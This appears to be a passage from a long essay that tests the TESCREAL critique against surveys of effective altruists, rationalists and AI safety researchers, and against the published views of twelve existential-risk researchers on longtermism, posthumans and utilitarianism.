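| Astral Codex Ten 2025 | 5,975 | 7.4% view Donald Trump favourably | – | – |
| AE Studio, effective altruists | About 250 | About 80% progressive, 2 people conservative | – | About 25% want longtermist causes to be the main focus, 45% do not |
| AE Studio, alignment researchers | About 125 | About 55% progressive, 4 people conservative | – | Over 60% support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development |
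| Field | 111 | – | 57% think some AIs may deserve moral concern | 77% think technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |

### Longtermism and digital minds

Rethink Priorities asked effective altruists whether they agreed with the strong form of longtermism, that "the most important consideration when it comes to doing good" is "the impact of our actions on the very long-term future". In 2022, 46% agreed, 37% disagreed and only about 17% were in the middle. In 2024, Pedersen and Moss again found two camps, with average agreement down by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. The question probably understates sympathy for longtermism, since someone who holds only the moderate form has good reason to disagree with it.

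A second item was the statement that "most expected value in the future comes from digital minds' experiences", or from those of other nonbiological beings. It is the closest of any statement in these surveys to the civilisation of digital people that Torres describes as the shared vision, though agreeing with it is not quite the same as wanting such a future. In 2022, 27% of effective altruists agreed and 43% disagreed. In 2024 agreement rose very slightly, but the answers still clustered at "strongly disagree" and at the neutral midpoint.

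In 2022, 46% of respondents accepted strong longtermism and 27% agreed that most of the future's value lies in digital minds. At most 27% can have accepted both, so at least 19 of every 46 strong longtermists, or 41%, did not agree with the claim about digital minds.

The true number was probably higher. Elsey and Moss report that correlations within a group of four ideas, which includes these two, ranged from 0.21 to 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If we treat the answers as a simple yes or no, the share of people who accept both beliefs is

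p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)),

where p and q are the shares who accept each belief and r is the correlation. With p = 0.46 and q = 0.27, chance alone would give 12%. The lowest correlation raises this to 17% and the highest to 23%. So somewhere between 37% and 50% of the longtermists accepted the claim about digital minds, compared with less than a fifth of everyone else. This is a rough estimate, because the published correlations come from five-point answers.

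These beliefs therefore cluster, as Torres would predict. But even among effective altruists who think the far future matters most, probably no more than half say that its value lies mainly in digital minds, and the share is smaller in the movement as a whole.

### Which beliefs go with which risks

The EA Survey can also partly test whether a vision of a vast digital future drives concern about catastrophes in general, because it records both people's beliefs about the future and which risks they want to prioritise. If it does, people who accept that vision should give all the major risks higher priority than other members do.

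Respondents who accepted strong longtermism or the statement about digital minds rated AI risk higher and global poverty lower. So did respondents who were comfortable supporting projects with a small chance of a huge benefit and those who said they were roughly neutral about risk.

Elsey and Moss found much weaker associations between these ideas and support for biosecurity or nuclear security, and in the 2024 data Pedersen and Moss found that none of the ideas was strongly related to either. Low support doesn't explain the result for biosecurity, since 15% of respondents in 2024 called it the top priority and another 47% called it a near-top priority. Effective altruists who reject longtermism and doubt the importance of digital minds evidently want to prevent pandemics about as much as those who accept both. They may expect a pandemic to kill many people now alive, as COVID-19 did.

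The result for AI is harder to interpret. A reader of the 2024 report argued that most people who worry about AI expect trouble within ten years or so, and don't need to care about distant generations to justify the worry. One of the researchers replied that people who gave AI a high rating also allocated almost twice as much money to longtermist causes. But that option was labelled "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so someone who feared only for people now alive would have had to put AI there too.

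The researcher's other point is stronger, because respondents who agreed with the explicit statement about the long-term future also tended to give AI higher ratings. But this doesn't show that they were longtermists first. Someone convinced that superintelligence is near may conclude that the present generation has unusual power over the far future, and become a longtermist as a result.

### Engaged and casual members

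Torres argues that the most influential members of these movements often hold the most radical views. If so, averages across all survey respondents could hide those members' views. Respondents to the EA Survey rate their own engagement on a five-point scale. The top level describes people who help to lead a local group or work for an effective altruist organisation. Rethink Priorities compares respondents at the top two levels with those at the other three.

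| | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes (2022) | 47% | 26% |
| Gave their highest rating only to neartermist causes (2022) | 13% | 31% |
| Share of resources they would give to longtermist causes (2024) | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Share they would give to near-term causes that help people (2024) | 29.6% | 45.8% |

The critic is right that highly engaged members differ from the rest. They were also more likely to accept strong longtermism and the statement about digital minds. But in 2024 even they would have given more than 60% of the movement's resources to causes outside the longtermist category, including poverty and farm animals.

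The 47% in the first row also doesn't measure how many engaged members are longtermists. Rethink Priorities counted AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks as longtermist causes, and global poverty and mental health as neartermist ones. Its researchers say they use these labels for convenience and people may favour a cause for other reasons. The weak associations for pandemics and nuclear war suggest that many people do have other reasons.

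AE Studio concluded instead that committed effective altruists were lukewarm about longtermism and found poverty and animal welfare more promising. Only about 30% of the effective altruists it surveyed said they had a positive view of the movement's shift towards longtermist causes, and about 35% said they did not. Nearly twice as many disagreed as agreed that "longtermist causes should be the primary focus in effective altruism".

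A Rethink Priorities researcher disputed this in the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The EA Survey had reached more than 500 people working for effective altruist organisations and about 800 doing direct work on a cause. Both groups put AI and biosecurity first. The researcher also objected to AE Studio's question about how "promising" each cause was, because a person can call every cause promising without saying which should get the money.

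Rethink Priorities has the better evidence on which causes people prioritize, since its samples are larger and it asked about resources. AE Studio's result could also be correct, because a person can rate AI as the most urgent cause and still not want the whole movement to focus on it.

The gap between engaged and casual members could arise because longtermists find more to do in the movement and so stay, or because the movement changes people's minds. There is some evidence that it changes minds. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 cause prioritization* found that 42% of the effective altruists surveyed had changed their main cause since joining, and 54% of those, or about 23% of all respondents, had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. Most of those who switched had moved away from global poverty. The report cautions against reading too much into the link between involvement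 and priorities, because the survey had no perfect measure of priorities.

Leaders seem to prioritise existential risks even more than survey respondents do. In the 2023 supplement, respondents on average allocated 23.2% of resources to AI risk and 16.0% to other existential risks, a total of 39.2%, and 29.7% to global health and development. Elsey and Moss compared these figures with the allocations that attendees of a leaders' forum favoured in 2019. The leaders wanted more for AI and other existential risks and less for global health and farm animals. The two groups answered more than four years apart, so some of the difference may be due to timing.

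More recent surveys of leaders provide less information about beliefs. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* asked 25 people at an invitation-only meeting mainly about funding and hiring. Organisers of such meetings can also influence the results by choosing whom to invite. One critic, commenting on *Survey of AI safety*, a poll of leaders in AI safety and existential risk, complained that the organisers had chosen people partly for their shared outlook, given them memos by central figures to read, and then polled them. The critic guessed that this group represented about 30% of the thinking in the field.

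Members also misjudge one another's views. AE Studio asked its respondents to predict what the rest of their community would say. The effective altruists expected more than 40% to agree that longtermist causes should be the main focus, but only about 25% did. They also expected others to choose AI and existential risk as the most promising causes. These predictions were closer to how large funders were spending their money than to what respondents themselves thought. If active members mistake the funders' priorities for everyone's, an outside critic who reads mostly famous authors could easily do the same, and so could a former insider such as Torres, whose guide for journalists draws on their years in the movement.

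### Politics, ethics and intelligence

Few effective altruists share the extropians' libertarian politics. In the 2024 EA Survey, 7.3% called themselves libertarian, and people on the left outnumbered people on the right by more than 15 to one. Of 228 people who had placed themselves on the left in 2022 and gave a political position again in 2024, 61 (27%) had moved to the centre-left.

Rationalists are closer to the extropians in this respect. A quarter of the LessWrong respondents chose "libertarian", although liberals and social democrats together made up more than half. Part of the gap between rationalists and effective altruists comes from the questions, because the LessWrong census offered a list of political labels while the EA Survey used a left-right scale with some extra options. But a difference this large probably reflects more than wording. It fits the history, since Yudkowsky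 came to rationalism from the extropian mailing list and the founders of effective altruism mostly did not. Demographics could also explain it without any extropian influence, since half of the census respondents lived in the United States and more than half worked or studied in computing.

The alignment researchers fall between the two groups. AE Studio gave them a standard moral values questionnaire that measures how much people care about compassion, tradition and liberty. "Liberty" here includes opposition to excessive government control. Alignment researchers scored higher on liberty and lower on compassion than effective altruists did, and both groups cared little for tradition. A researcher's liberty score was the best single predictor of their opinion on pausing AI development. Even so, most of the alignment researchers supported a pause or a dramatic slowdown, which an extropian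 of the 1990s would have strongly opposed.

On ethics, 63.9% of LessWrong respondents leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Another 16.2% leaned towards virtue ethics, which is based on good character, and 5.5% towards deontology, which is based on duties and rights. In the smaller census a year earlier, 61.7% leaned towards consequentialism, according to *2022 Survey Results*.

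But consequentialism is much broader than total utilitarianism and is compatible with a person-affecting view. So the figure supports Torres's claim that utilitarian thinking has influenced rationalists, but it does not measure how many of them are total utilitarians.

Gebru and Torres also accuse these movements of a preoccupation with intelligence. AE Studio asked both its groups how much they valued high intelligence and how much they thought their community did. Effective altruists overestimated their community's regard for intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, and underestimated how much others valued hard work, collaboration and people skills. They believe their movement prizes intelligence very highly, but few say they do so themselves. If these answers are honest, the preoccupation is partly a reputation that members help sustain by expecting it of one another, though some may have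 given the less elitist answer because it sounded better.

Online discussion can mislead in a similar way. Comments on Scott Alexander's posts about crime had given him the impression that his readers wanted much harsher punishments. But in his 2025 survey, 86% wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and two-thirds wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times. The substantial support for "human biodiversity" in the 2020 survey of the same readership showed that readers who don't comment are not always milder than those who do.

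### How far rationalism overlaps with its neighbours

The LessWrong census measures the overlap between rationalism and effective altruism, two of the seven movements in the TESCREAL label. Of the 542 people who answered whether they considered themselves effective altruists, 153 (28.2%) said yes, 188 (34.7%) said "sorta", and 201 (37.1%) said no. The share of the general population who would say yes is surely tiny, so the overlap is far greater than chance would produce. The claim that the movements overlap therefore holds for this pair, although only a minority of respondents said yes outright.

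We can't infer from this what percentage of effective altruists are rationalists. The two percentages can differ greatly when one group is larger than the other. For example, nearly all professional violinists can read music, but few people who can read music are professional violinists. The *2022 Survey Results* post warns against inferring one percentage from the other.

People also rated how strongly they identified with various labels, on a scale from 1 to 7. 78% rated themselves above the midpoint for "rationalist", compared with 44% for "effective altruist" and 43% for "longtermist". If 78 out of 100 people are rationalists and 43 are longtermists, at least 21 and at most 43 must be both, so between 27% and 55% of the self-described rationalists were also longtermists. The published totals cannot narrow that range, but they show that longtermism was neither rare nor close to universal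 among the rationalists.

The best survey item on transhumanism is about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology will revive them. Of 526 LessWrong respondents, 24 (4.6%) had signed up or were finishing the paperwork. Another 153 (29%) wanted to sign up but had not done so or could not where they lived. A further 29% did not want to, and most of the rest were still considering it. This level of interest is unusually high, and it shows that some people on LessWrong hold a transhumanist hope.

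Cryonics is a personal hope, however, and a modest one, since the median respondent put the chance of it working at 10%. Someone may want to be frozen because they do not want to die, without having any opinion about whether humanity should become a new species. A person who does want a posthuman civilisation may still think cryonics is a waste of money.

### People who work on AI safety

The alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed are the only sizeable group in these surveys who definitely work on an existential risk. More than 60% agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". They generally did not think current research was on course to make advanced AI safe in time, and most did not expect AGI within five years.

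Critics could draw on the researchers' other answers. The researchers tended to reject the idea that people should avoid alignment research if it might also make AI more capable. Most evidently saw no contradiction between wanting AI to develop more slowly and doing work that could speed it up a little. AE Studio attributes this to a belief that companies were already moving so fast that the researchers' own work would hardly add to the pace. Gebru and Torres would probably reply that many such small contributions can add up to a large one.

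Field's survey is useful mainly for comparing safety researchers with other AI experts. Field defined AGI as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists, and asked when people should build it. The options were never; "eventually, but not soon"; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". This supports Torres's view that people who fear AGI usually still want it eventually, but it doesn't show what they want it for, which could simply be a cure for cancer.

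The safety researchers also agreed less than the other groups that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. They averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry professionals. On the statement that some present or future AIs "may be moral patients, with their own welfare", they averaged 4.29, about a point above the other two groups. Field says support for this idea was similar across groups, which does not fit these averages very well.

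However, the averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that also paid for the survey. Seven people with such similar backgrounds are too few to show what safety researchers in general think.

The larger group of ordinary AI experts provides better evidence. Of the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Very few can have got this opinion from reading Yudkowsky closely. Only 23% of respondents knew even a little about "coherent extrapolated volition", his 2004 proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. So at least 54% thought catastrophic risks deserved concern while knowing next to nothing about one of his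 best-known ideas.

That opinion is fairly weak, though. In the same survey, 43% said that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Surveys by the research group AI Impacts, which cover thousands of researchers who have published machine-learning papers, are a stronger sign of concern outside the movements. According to Field, roughly 40% of these researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

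People who knew more about safety research were more concerned. For example, among people who knew little about "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 41% agreed that we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the subject well or fairly well. Field suggests that sceptics may not have read the arguments. A critic could take the same figures to mean that people pick up the movement's fears by studying the literature. Both explanations assume that reading comes before concern, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

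In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each person one of four texts. Three warned about the risks of advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. People's opinions hardly changed, and Field found no statistically significant difference between the texts. The experiment tested only a few minutes of reading, so years among colleagues who share a worldview might still change experts' opinions.

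### Who the samples leave out

All these surveys depend on volunteers, and people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it, which can skew the results considerably. Suppose that half of the 1,090 people Field emailed thought AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If 15% of those 545 people replied but only 5% of the others did, Field would have received about 82 replies from the first group and 27 from the second. Three-quarters of the respondents would then have held that view, almost exactly the share that Field found.

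Nobody can calculate a response rate for surveys of effective altruists, because no list of members exists. Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged members are less likely to take part. Fewer people answered in 2024 than in 2022, so some apparent changes of opinion may be changes in who replied.

Very small percentages call for particular caution because a few joke answers can affect them. When the LessWrong census asked how likely it was that Barack Obama was secretly a hippopotamus, two people said it was practically certain. Six people in the same census called themselves reactionaries, and some of them may have been joking too.

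A more serious problem for testing the TESCREAL label is that AE Studio found nearly all the alignment researchers it surveyed through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Researchers who read neither site were unlikely to hear about the survey. It therefore cannot show what share of alignment researchers are rationalists or effective altruists, and its respondents may hold views closer to those movements' than the profession as a whole does.

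The surveys of effective altruists and rationalists have the opposite limitation, because most of their respondents do not study existential risks. In the 2024 EA Survey, 18.5% gave research as their main career strategy, but that includes research on any subject, such as poverty or farm animals. Only 15.6% of the LessWrong respondents worked or studied in AI. Software developers who read LessWrong are a poor proxy for volcanologists who study global famine, who are probably in none of these samples.

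Of these surveys, the LessWrong census comes closest to covering the whole bundle. It included questions on how far people identified as rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists, whether they wanted cryonics, and when they expected the singularity. The median answer to the last question was 2040, but 161 of the 558 respondents gave no year, some perhaps because they do not expect a singularity. The published results do not cover extropianism, cosmism, or whether respondents want humanity to become posthuman. They also do not show whether respondents would regard a long, comfortable future for unenhanced humans as a catastrophe, which it would be under Bostrom's 2002 definition.

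## What leading existential-risk researchers say they believe

Surveys miss many of the people whose books and papers define a field, but those people have explained in print why they think extinction would be bad and what kind of future they hope for. Reading their work is a direct way to test whether the most prominent supposed adherents of a shared doctrine hold it.

### Choosing twelve people

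This section compares twelve people. Six are the field's most published authors, and the other six wrote or co-wrote its best-known books. The selection follows a fixed rule because hand-picked examples could make the field look almost wholly transhumanist or hardly transhumanist at all.

FJehn (2023), in *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles*, counted each author's papers in a bibliography run by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The top six were Seth Baum, David Denkenberger, Joshua Pearce, Bostrom, Roman Yampolskiy and Torres. Torres cites ranking sixth, along with ten years in the movement, as proof of knowing the community from the inside. The book authors are Ord, MacAskill, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Stuart Russell and Luke Kemp, and Bostrom would qualify by either papers or books.

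Readers pointed out that the list doesn't account for a paper's influence, leaves out people who mostly publish outside journals, such as the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, and includes only one woman. The rule used in this report selects no women. But a much larger count put similar researchers at the top. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, searched an open database for every document that mentions existential or global catastrophic risk. Baum and Denkenberger were again the most prolific authors, while Bostrom, Ord and Ćirković had the most impact, judged mainly by citations.

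Several of the twelve have written together, so their views are not independent evidence. Denkenberger and Pearce are frequent co-authors, as are Yudkowsky and Soares. Baum, Yampolskiy and Torres wrote a 2018 paper on humanity's long-term trajectories with 11 others, four of whom appear lower down the list of 25. The paper doesn't state a shared doctrine, although one could easily spread through such a small network. It concludes that shaping the distant future is especially important under some ethical frameworks, and leaves the choice of framework open.

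### What they wrote

The comparison uses five propositions:

- **Future generations.** The loss of future generations is the main reason extinction would be bad.
- **Posthumans.** Creating posthumans is desirable.
- **Space.** Humanity should settle space.
- **Total utilitarianism.** Total utilitarianism is correct.
- **Present people.** The case for reducing extinction risk stands on the interests of people alive now.

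Denkenberger and Pearce, both engineers, study how to feed people if ash or soot blocked out the sun. In a 2016 paper they considered a 10% fall in the world's harvests, which they expected to kill about 500 million people. Humanity would survive such a famine. They calculated that preparing alternative foods would cost at most $400 for each life saved, far less than most charities spend. In a 2022 paper with two colleagues, they also estimated the value of such foods to the long-term future, since civilisation might collapse after a worse famine and never recover.

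Baum gives great weight to the distant future. According to Jehn and colleagues, his argument in a 2015 paper on the subject is similar to Bostrom's from 2003, but he concludes that concern for the near future alone justifies most measures against catastrophe. In a 2016 chapter on the ethics of outer space, Baum argues that space colonies could be of paramount importance if good consequences count equally wherever they occur.

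Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues in a 2024 book that nobody has shown how to control a superintelligence. People with any of the moral views above could accept that argument, so his row in the table is blank. He has also described a utopian use of AI, suggesting in 2019 that it could give each person a simulated universe of their own so that people with incompatible values would not have to compromise.

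Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, bases *Human Compatible* (2019) on the idea that machines should learn and serve human preferences. He discusses Parfit's puzzles about population size without claiming to solve them. He responds to proposals that people merge with machines to keep up with them by saying that people may have made a mistake somewhere if they need brain surgery to survive their own technology.

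In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone now alive. Both also hope for much more than survival. In a 2009 series of essays on what would make a good future, Yudkowsky wanted people to keep growing more intelligent, though slowly enough to absorb the change. Brennan counts him among those who think our descendants should spread across the stars. Yudkowsky's position on utilitarianism is less clear. He has argued for adding up tiny harms across vast numbers of people, but in a 2007 essay he denied that happiness is the only thing worth having. In his 2022 post "Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient", Soares grades possible outcomes by how much of the future's potential value they achieve.

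Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, and Carla Zoe Cremer criticize the field's moral foundations in *Democratising Risk*. They object to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines utilitarianism, transhumanism and longtermism, because few people outside the field share it. They also ask how the study of extinction could include a wider range of hopes for the future. In "Climate Endgame" (2022), Kemp and ten colleagues call for research on the worst climate scenarios and note that extreme heat could affect billions of people within decades.

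Torres now rejects nearly all of the vision. In their 2023 history, *Human Extinction*, they favour the view that extinction is bad only because of how it would happen, including the suffering and deaths of those alive at the time. The 2026 guide describes what Torres believed as a member of the movement from 2009 to 2019. But in a 2018 article, "Space Colonization and Suffering Risks", Torres argued that settling space could lead to endless wars and should be put off or avoided. By their own dates, then, they publicly opposed one of the doctrine's main goals while still a member. Torres also recalls being "mortified" by Kurzweil's vision at first and embracing it only after deciding that nothing could stop it.

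The rows for Ord and MacAskill are based mainly on *The Precipice* and *What We Owe the Future*. Bostrom's row also uses his 2008 essay "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" and a 2009 blog post on moral uncertainty.

In the table, "mixed" covers conditional and divided positions. "Yes" in the last column means the author has made a case for preventing catastrophe that gives no weight to creating future people. Kemp's "no" means he rejects the proposition as a basis for the field. A dash means the table records no position, though the person may well have one.

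| | Future generations | Posthumans | Space | Total utilitarianism | Present people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum | Yes: 2015 paper | – | Mixed: 2016 chapter | – | Mixed: 2015 paper |
| Denkenberger | Mixed: 2022 paper | – | – | – | Yes: 2016 paper |
| Pearce | Mixed: 2022 paper | – | – | – | Yes: 2016 paper |
| Bostrom | Yes: 2013 paper on existential risk | Yes: 2008 essay | Yes: "Astronomical Waste" | Mixed: 2009 post | Mixed: "Astronomical Waste" |
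| Yampolskiy | – | – | – | – | – |
| Torres | No: *Human Extinction* | No: 2026 guide | No: 2018 article | No: *Human Extinction* | Yes: *Human Extinction* |
| Ord | Yes: *The Precipice* | Yes: *The Precipice* | Yes: *The Precipice* | Mixed: *The Precipice* | Yes: *The Precipice* |
| MacAskill | Yes: *What We Owe the Future* | Mixed: *What We Owe the Future* | Mixed: *What We Owe the Future* | Mixed: *What We Owe the Future* | Yes: 2022 comment |
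| Yudkowsky | – | Yes: 2009 essays | Yes: Brennan's account | Mixed: 2007 essay | Yes: 2025 book |
| Soares | Mixed: 2022 post | Yes: 2022 post | – | – | Yes: 2025 book |
| Russell | – | Mixed: *Human Compatible* | – | Mixed: *Human Compatible* | Yes: *Human Compatible* |
| Kemp | No: *Democratising Risk* | No: *Democratising Risk* | – | No: *Democratising Risk* | Yes: "Climate Endgame" |

Nine of the twelve researchers have made a case for reducing existential risk that rests on the interests of people alive now or when disaster strikes. This is the proposition with the most support in the table, and longtermism doesn't depend on it. None of the twelve plainly endorses total utilitarianism.

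Four of the twelve researchers want posthumans to exist, and three of those also clearly want to settle space. All four wrote famous books, but only Bostrom is among the six most published authors. Bostrom and Ord are also two of the three researchers whose work has had the most impact. The table partly supports Torres on influence, since the full vision is much easier to find among the field's best-known figures than among its most published authors, but it does not show that all twelve share a doctrine.

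### Arguments that need only people alive now

Baum's 2015 paper gives two arguments for preventing catastrophes that could persuade someone who doesn't care about the far future. The first is that many catastrophes could happen soon, so preventing them would protect people alive today. The second is that many precautions are worth taking for their other benefits. Better hospitals and disease surveillance, for example, save lives in an ordinary flu season as well as in an extreme pandemic.

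In their 2023 paper "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued for preventing catastrophes using the cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply. American agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost by putting a value on each death it would prevent, currently more than $10 million. In a country of 330 million people, a programme that lowered the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points would save 330,000 lives on average. At $10 million each, the programme would be worth up to $3.3 trillion to that country alone, without counting people not yet born.

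This argument works only if the risk is large enough for a programme to reduce it by that much. Someone who puts the total chance of extinction this century at one in a million would get a figure far below $3.3 trillion. The disagreement is then about probabilities, as it was for the islanders deciding whether to build a sea wall.

Even when the probabilities are high, the two ways of valuing extinction lead to different priorities. Suppose one disaster has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people and another has a 5% chance of killing two billion. The first would kill 80 million people on average and the second 100 million. Someone who counts only people alive today should worry more about the second, but a longtermist would usually worry far more about the first, because it would leave no survivors to rebuild.

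A bunker that keeps a few thousand people alive would do almost nothing for the average person now living, but it could save the species. Baum accepts that some measures make sense only for the sake of the far future, and Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about refuges. So researchers can truthfully say that their work doesn't need longtermism, but they would still have to explain any money they spend on bunkers.

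### Ord's several grounds

In *The Precipice*, Ord gives five reasons for preventing existential catastrophe. The first two are the harm it would do to people alive now and the loss of everything that future generations could have been and done.

The third concerns the past. Earlier generations built up knowledge and institutions they expected others to continue, and Ord borrows Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. On this view we hold this inheritance in trust, and destroying it would wrong those who passed it on. The fourth concerns humanity's character. Ord asks whether a species that took such risks with its own survival would be showing the recklessness and impatience we criticise in a person. The last concerns our possible place in the universe. If no other beings anywhere can understand the world and act morally, both abilities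 might disappear with humanity.

Most of these reasons don't depend on posthumans. A traditional conservative could accept the argument from the past, and someone who thinks humanity should stay on Earth could accept the argument from character. Ord defines existential risk as a threat to humanity's potential, which suggests that he gives most weight to the future, but he wants people who don't to have reasons of their own.

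Ord also hopes for a posthuman future. Science and Culture's *As an Approach to Ethics, Longtermerism Makes No Sense* (2026) reproduces passages from *The Precipice* that Torres selected for an essay in Salon. Ord writes that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy" and imagines people with new senses, such as the ability to detect magnetic fields. Torres is right to count this as transhumanism.

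But Ord wants humanity to reduce the risk of catastrophe to a low level first. It would then work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible, in a period he calls the Long Reflection. Whether this delay would protect people who want to stay as they are depends on who takes part and whether anyone could enforce the wait, and a critic might reasonably question both.

### MacAskill and moral uncertainty

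MacAskill thinks we don't know which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), he, Ord and the philosopher Krister Bykvist compare this to uncertainty about facts. They argue that if we can measure the values different theories assign on a common scale, we should judge an action by multiplying the value each theory gives it by the probability that the theory is right, then adding up the results.

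The sea wall shows how this works. With a 1% chance of a flood, the wall's net value is 40 − 100 = −60 units on the person-affecting view and 760 − 100 = 660 on total utilitarianism. If *c* is the probability that total utilitarianism is correct, the wall is worth building when

660*c* − 60(1 − *c*) > 0,

which is true if *c* is above 1/12, or about 8%. An islander who is 90% sure of the person-affecting view should still build it.

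Moral uncertainty can therefore bring someone very close to longtermism without their believing in it. If Bostrom's figures for the future population replaced the 900 descendants, even a tiny probability would be enough to decide the choice. Critics see this as a flaw, because the theory with the highest stakes wins almost regardless of how plausible it is. The calculation also assumes that a unit means the same under both theories. For cases where it doesn't, the three authors propose rescaling each theory's values so that the theories have equal influence. If there are only two options, the islanders should then follow whichever theory they think is more likely, and the threshold rises from 8% to 50%.

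In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill divides his confidence between the total view of population ethics and a "critical level" view, on which adding a person makes the world better only if that person's wellbeing is above some threshold. In practice he ends up with a low but positive threshold, which is close to total utilitarianism but avoids the repugnant conclusion.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill worries that the first space settlements could fix one group's values for good, and he sees this as a reason to delay them. Reviewers have sometimes described him as more certain than that. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* says that he argues for growth that will "fuel cosmic conquest by hyperintelligent beings". MacAskill said in a 2022 comment that a sane world would be doing far more about global catastrophes even if everybody cared only about the next 20 years.

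MacAskill's more recent work focuses less on extinction. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays he began publishing in 2025, partly with Fin Moorhouse, he argues that longtermists have paid too little attention to how good the future will be if humanity survives. If the chance of survival is 80%, and a surviving humanity would achieve only 10% of the value it could, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best possible. Removing every risk of extinction would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, with the same risk of extinction, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

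The argument depends mainly on the 10% figure. To support such a low number, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even a rich, free and peaceful society could lose most of the possible value through a single moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds or using the resources of space badly. This resembles Bostrom's early idea that a comfortable future could be a catastrophe, and Torres could fairly cite it as evidence that the grand vision persists. But Bostrom's comfortable future fails because people never become posthuman, while the society MacAskill and Moorhouse describe could fail by getting ethics wrong, whether or not it includes posthumans.

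### Bostrom from 2008 to 2026

Bostrom fits Torres's description best of the twelve. His "Letter from Utopia" (2008) is written as a message from a posthuman to a present-day human. The posthuman urges the human to conquer death, improve the mind and raise well-being beyond anything people can now imagine, and struggles to describe the "surpassing bliss and delight" that would follow.

Bostrom argues for this more soberly in his 2008 essay on becoming posthuman. He claims that some ways of being posthuman would be very good, and that it could be good for people alive now to become posthuman in one of those ways. He doesn't claim that every posthuman life would be worth wanting. In his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), he considers what would give people's lives purpose if technology could do everything for them, a problem the letter passed over.

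Bostrom's moral arguments have changed more than his hopes. In his 2013 paper, he argued that so many future lives are possible that even a tiny reduction in existential risk is more valuable than almost any ordinary good deed. But in the 2009 post, he had warned that people tend to be overconfident about morality and proposed imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to its probability. The theories bargain over what to do, so a theory can't outvote the rest just because the numbers involved are huge.

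In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom asks what would be best for people who already exist, setting aside future generations. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive will die of something if nothing changes. He finds that even a high chance of disaster can be worth accepting. He had made a similar point in "Astronomical Waste". His entry under "present people" is mixed because concern for the living can support either taking or avoiding a risk to everyone's life.

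Bostrom adopts this standpoint for the sake of analysis, so the paper doesn't show that he has given up his earlier view. It does show that someone can want a posthuman future without appealing to trillions of unborn people. The 2008 letter made no such appeal either, and instead described what its living reader could become.

### Whether they say less than they believe

Torres could object that a table of published statements shows what researchers want outsiders to think rather than what they believe. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) comes close to this objection by telling readers that "AI safety" doesn't mean what they suppose, and also suspects a coordinated effort to publicise one researcher's resignation from Anthropic. Brennan says Torres also criticises the movement for giving advice on how to talk to journalists, and replies that every social movement does this.

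The best evidence for the objection comes from MacAskill. He defended strong longtermism in the academic paper with Greaves, then a moderate form in a bestselling book for the general public. In the 2022 comment, he said he preferred to promote what he and his colleagues fundamentally believe, or a weaker version that leads in the same direction. Someone who read only the book would underestimate how far the academic argument goes. But MacAskill has hardly hidden his views, since anyone can read the paper. An author may also choose a weaker premise because more people can accept it and it is sufficient for the conclusion.

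Soares is another possible case. The 2025 book emphasizes the danger to everyone alive, while his 2022 post, on a website read mostly by rationalists, measures outcomes against the whole potential of the future. These positions are compatible, but the emphasis changes with the audience. Ord, by contrast, described his hopes for transformed humans in a trade paperback, which suggests he wasn't trying to hide transhumanism from the public.

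A systematic check would compare two texts by each author from about the same time, one for insiders and one for the public. Readers who didn't know the author or the intended audience would score both texts on the five propositions. If audience made no difference, the public text would be milder about half the time. It would be milder for ten or more of twelve authors only about 2% of the time, so chance would be a poor explanation for that result. Private letters would be even better evidence, and a former insider like Torres may have some.

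Funders' motives are harder to hide in their spending than in their writing. If a funder claims to be thinking only of people alive now but pays for bunkers that would save a few thousand, the spending reveals another motive. If the funder instead pays for famine relief plans that would save hundreds of millions in a disaster humanity was certain to survive, that is a reason to believe the public statement. This check works only if Torres also agrees beforehand what would count against the objection. If bold statements are taken as admissions and moderate ones as attempts to hide the same beliefs, nothing researchers write could show that they believe something else.

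## The dispute over building superintelligence

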